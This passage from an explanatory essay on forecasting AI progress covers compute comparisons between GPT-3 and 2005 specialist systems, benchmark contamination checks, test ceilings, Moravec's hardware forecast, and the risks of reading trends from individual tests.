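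The calculation assumes that GPT-3 does each task as well as the specialist, but it scores lower on English-to-French translation. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the models, which is lower for small specialised ones. The number of tasks depends partly on how they are counted. Counting two-digit and three-digit addition as separate tasks, rather than as one, would make GPT-3 look more efficient.

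The ranking does not always reverse. Turney's program took nine days on the analogy questions, and its search engine ran on 16 processors. If each processor did a billion operations a second, the total was about 1.2 × 10^16 operations. GPT-3's training computation would have to be divided among about 25 million such tasks to match that figure. Turney also relied on a search engine, a parser and a thesaurus that served other projects, so a full account would include a share of the computation behind those too.

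The general model saves most on human labour, which a count of operations also omits. Turney had to design a new method for analogies, while a GPT-3 user only had to write some examples. Computing was so expensive in 2005 that designing a method was often cheaper.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a general model once and then adapting it to each task. On Winogrande, a harder test of ambiguous pronouns, RoBERTa scored 79 per cent after further training on examples, and GPT-3 scored 77.7 per cent with examples in its prompt. GPT-3's pretraining used about 70 times as much computation as RoBERTa's.

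Comparing two general models avoids most of these problems, because each model's training compute serves many tasks. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later open model from OpenAI trained with about as much compute. The later model did much better on the MMLU knowledge test, which implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, though even this rate depends on which older model is chosen.

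### Test questions in the training text

Web text used to train a model may include the questions used to test it. This problem is worse for general models than for the systems of 2005, because developers of general models collect text without knowing which tests people will later use.

Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that occurred both in a test and in GPT-2's training text. In common language-modelling tests, an average of 3.2 per cent of the sequences also occurred in GPT-2's training text, and 5.9 per cent occurred in the tests' own official training sets. Older specialised models could therefore benefit from overlap too. On the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 had the smaller advantage, with an overlap of 0.9 per cent compared with 2.7 per cent for the official training set.

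Overlap with the training text seems to have had little effect on GPT-2's scores. Removing every LAMBADA question with any overlap lowered its accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. About 15 per cent of the news articles in CoQA were in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on them. The CoQA questions could not have been in the training text because they were released after it was collected.

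GPT-3's developers tried to remove test material before training, but a programming error left some of it in, and they could not afford to train the model again. They then searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the test questions and the training text, and compared scores on the full tests with scores on the questions that had no match. The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but leaving out the flagged questions hardly changed most scores.

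The Winograd test was one of the exceptions. GPT-3's training text contained 132 of the test's 273 questions in some form, and the model scored 2.6 per cent lower on the questions without a match. OpenAI did not report scores on several tests drawn from Wikipedia because nearly all of their text was in the training data. The Penn Treebank did not have this problem because it is older than the modern web.

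Searching for matching sequences can miss a question that someone has reworded or translated. GPT-3's developers had stronger evidence against memorisation in arithmetic. They found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which would be odd if it had simply memorised the answers.

Developers can also raise scores without using any test questions, by choosing training text that resembles a test. Epoch AI's newsletter warns that scores raised this way can overstate progress, because such training improves what is easy to measure more than what people use models for. Entrants in 2005 also tuned their systems to tests, but each did so openly and for one test.

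### Ceilings and surrounding software

Few tests are useful for two decades. When the best systems approach the maximum score, further improvement hardly shows, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Epoch AI's newsletter gives this as a reason estimates of long-run progress are so uncertain. Comparing systems from 2005 and 2026 would require linking several tests of increasing difficulty, each covering only a few years.

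A test can also be too hard to show progress. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the largest model got 80 per cent right. Any improvement among the smaller models would barely have shown on this test.

Scores also depend on the software around a model. A filter that blocked common words unlikely to end a sentence raised GPT-2's accuracy on LAMBADA from 52.7 to 63.2 per cent. On factual questions, a smaller system that could search 21 million documents scored 44.5 per cent, well above GPT-3, which had no documents to search.

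Turney's system included a search engine and a thesaurus, so a comparison with 2005 that gave a modern model no tools would put the model at a disadvantage his system did not have.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

Some forecasters reason from hardware instead of using these tests. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers gain access to faster computers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

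He based his estimate on the retina, the part of the eye that detects light. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he explained that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions a second. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina does.

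His hardware forecast was accurate, if one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP. A GeForce 7800 GTX could do 2 × 10^11 FLOP a second in 2005. Reaching 10^14, his estimate for the brain, required a 500-fold increase, or nine doublings, which would take until 2023 at one doubling every two years. An H100, which anyone can now rent by the hour, is about ten times as fast as his estimate.

The forecast is also less sensitive to errors than it looks. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls a 1970s estimate of only 10^12 operations a second, a hundredth of his later figure. Because hardware improves exponentially, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about 13 years.

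Hardware alone was not enough, however. BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations a second by 2005, when the best entailment programs were right 58.6 per cent of the time. This is consistent with Moravec's argument, because few AI researchers could use a supercomputer. But the argument is hard to test, because it includes no estimate of how long after the hardware the abilities should arrive. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after the hardware became cheap.

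The estimate also covers only the speed needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one. At 10^14 FLOP a second, a machine with enough memory could do the arithmetic for nearly 300 tokens of GPT-3's output every second, but would need about 100 years to train the model. In twenty years, roughly the length of a human upbringing, it would perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3's training took five times as much computation, and Grok 4's about 8,000 times as much. A forecaster who used only the brain's speed would have badly underestimated how much computing power developers would need.

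Moravec correctly predicted the decade in which machines would become far more capable, but a single correct forecast cannot show that hardware caused the improvement, since training text and methods also changed. He expected the machines to be robots, and his calculation gave no reason to expect that predicting text would work so well.

### Inferring slow progress from separate tasks

Someone looking at the 2005 entailment contest could reasonably have argued that progress would be very slow. Sixteen teams, some with logical provers and hand-built databases, had done little better than guessing. If each of 10,000 language tasks took one team five years, 100 teams would need 500 years to finish them all.

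The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if work on one task does not help with the others. That was mostly true of the methods of 2005. It stopped being true when one training run could improve performance on many tasks at once, as happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Slow progress on separate tasks was therefore good evidence about the methods researchers were using, but not about methods they had not yet tried.

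A more recent case shows that a forecaster can easily misread a single test. In 2020 some researchers argued against further scaling because doubling a model's size had raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder. That is just over three doublings, so their trend implied a gain of about 5 points. GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points with no examples in the prompt, and by 18 when the prompt included examples that presented each passage as a sentence with a blank to fill in.

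Most of that larger gain came from making the task clear, which suggests that the slow trend was partly due to how the task had been posed. LAMBADA accepts only the last word of a sentence, but a model given just the passage has no indication that the next word must end the sentence. With the new prompts, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion.

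Inferring general progress from higher scores on many tests is also risky. When one cause raises 50 scores, they are not 50 independent signs of progress, and tasks outside the tests may not have improved. GPT-3 was no better than guessing at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 49.4 per cent. It also restored fewer than 1 per cent of words spelled backwards, a task made harder because tokens hide individual letters. Such failures can come from the training, the way the text is divided into tokens or the wording of the prompt, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the score alone.
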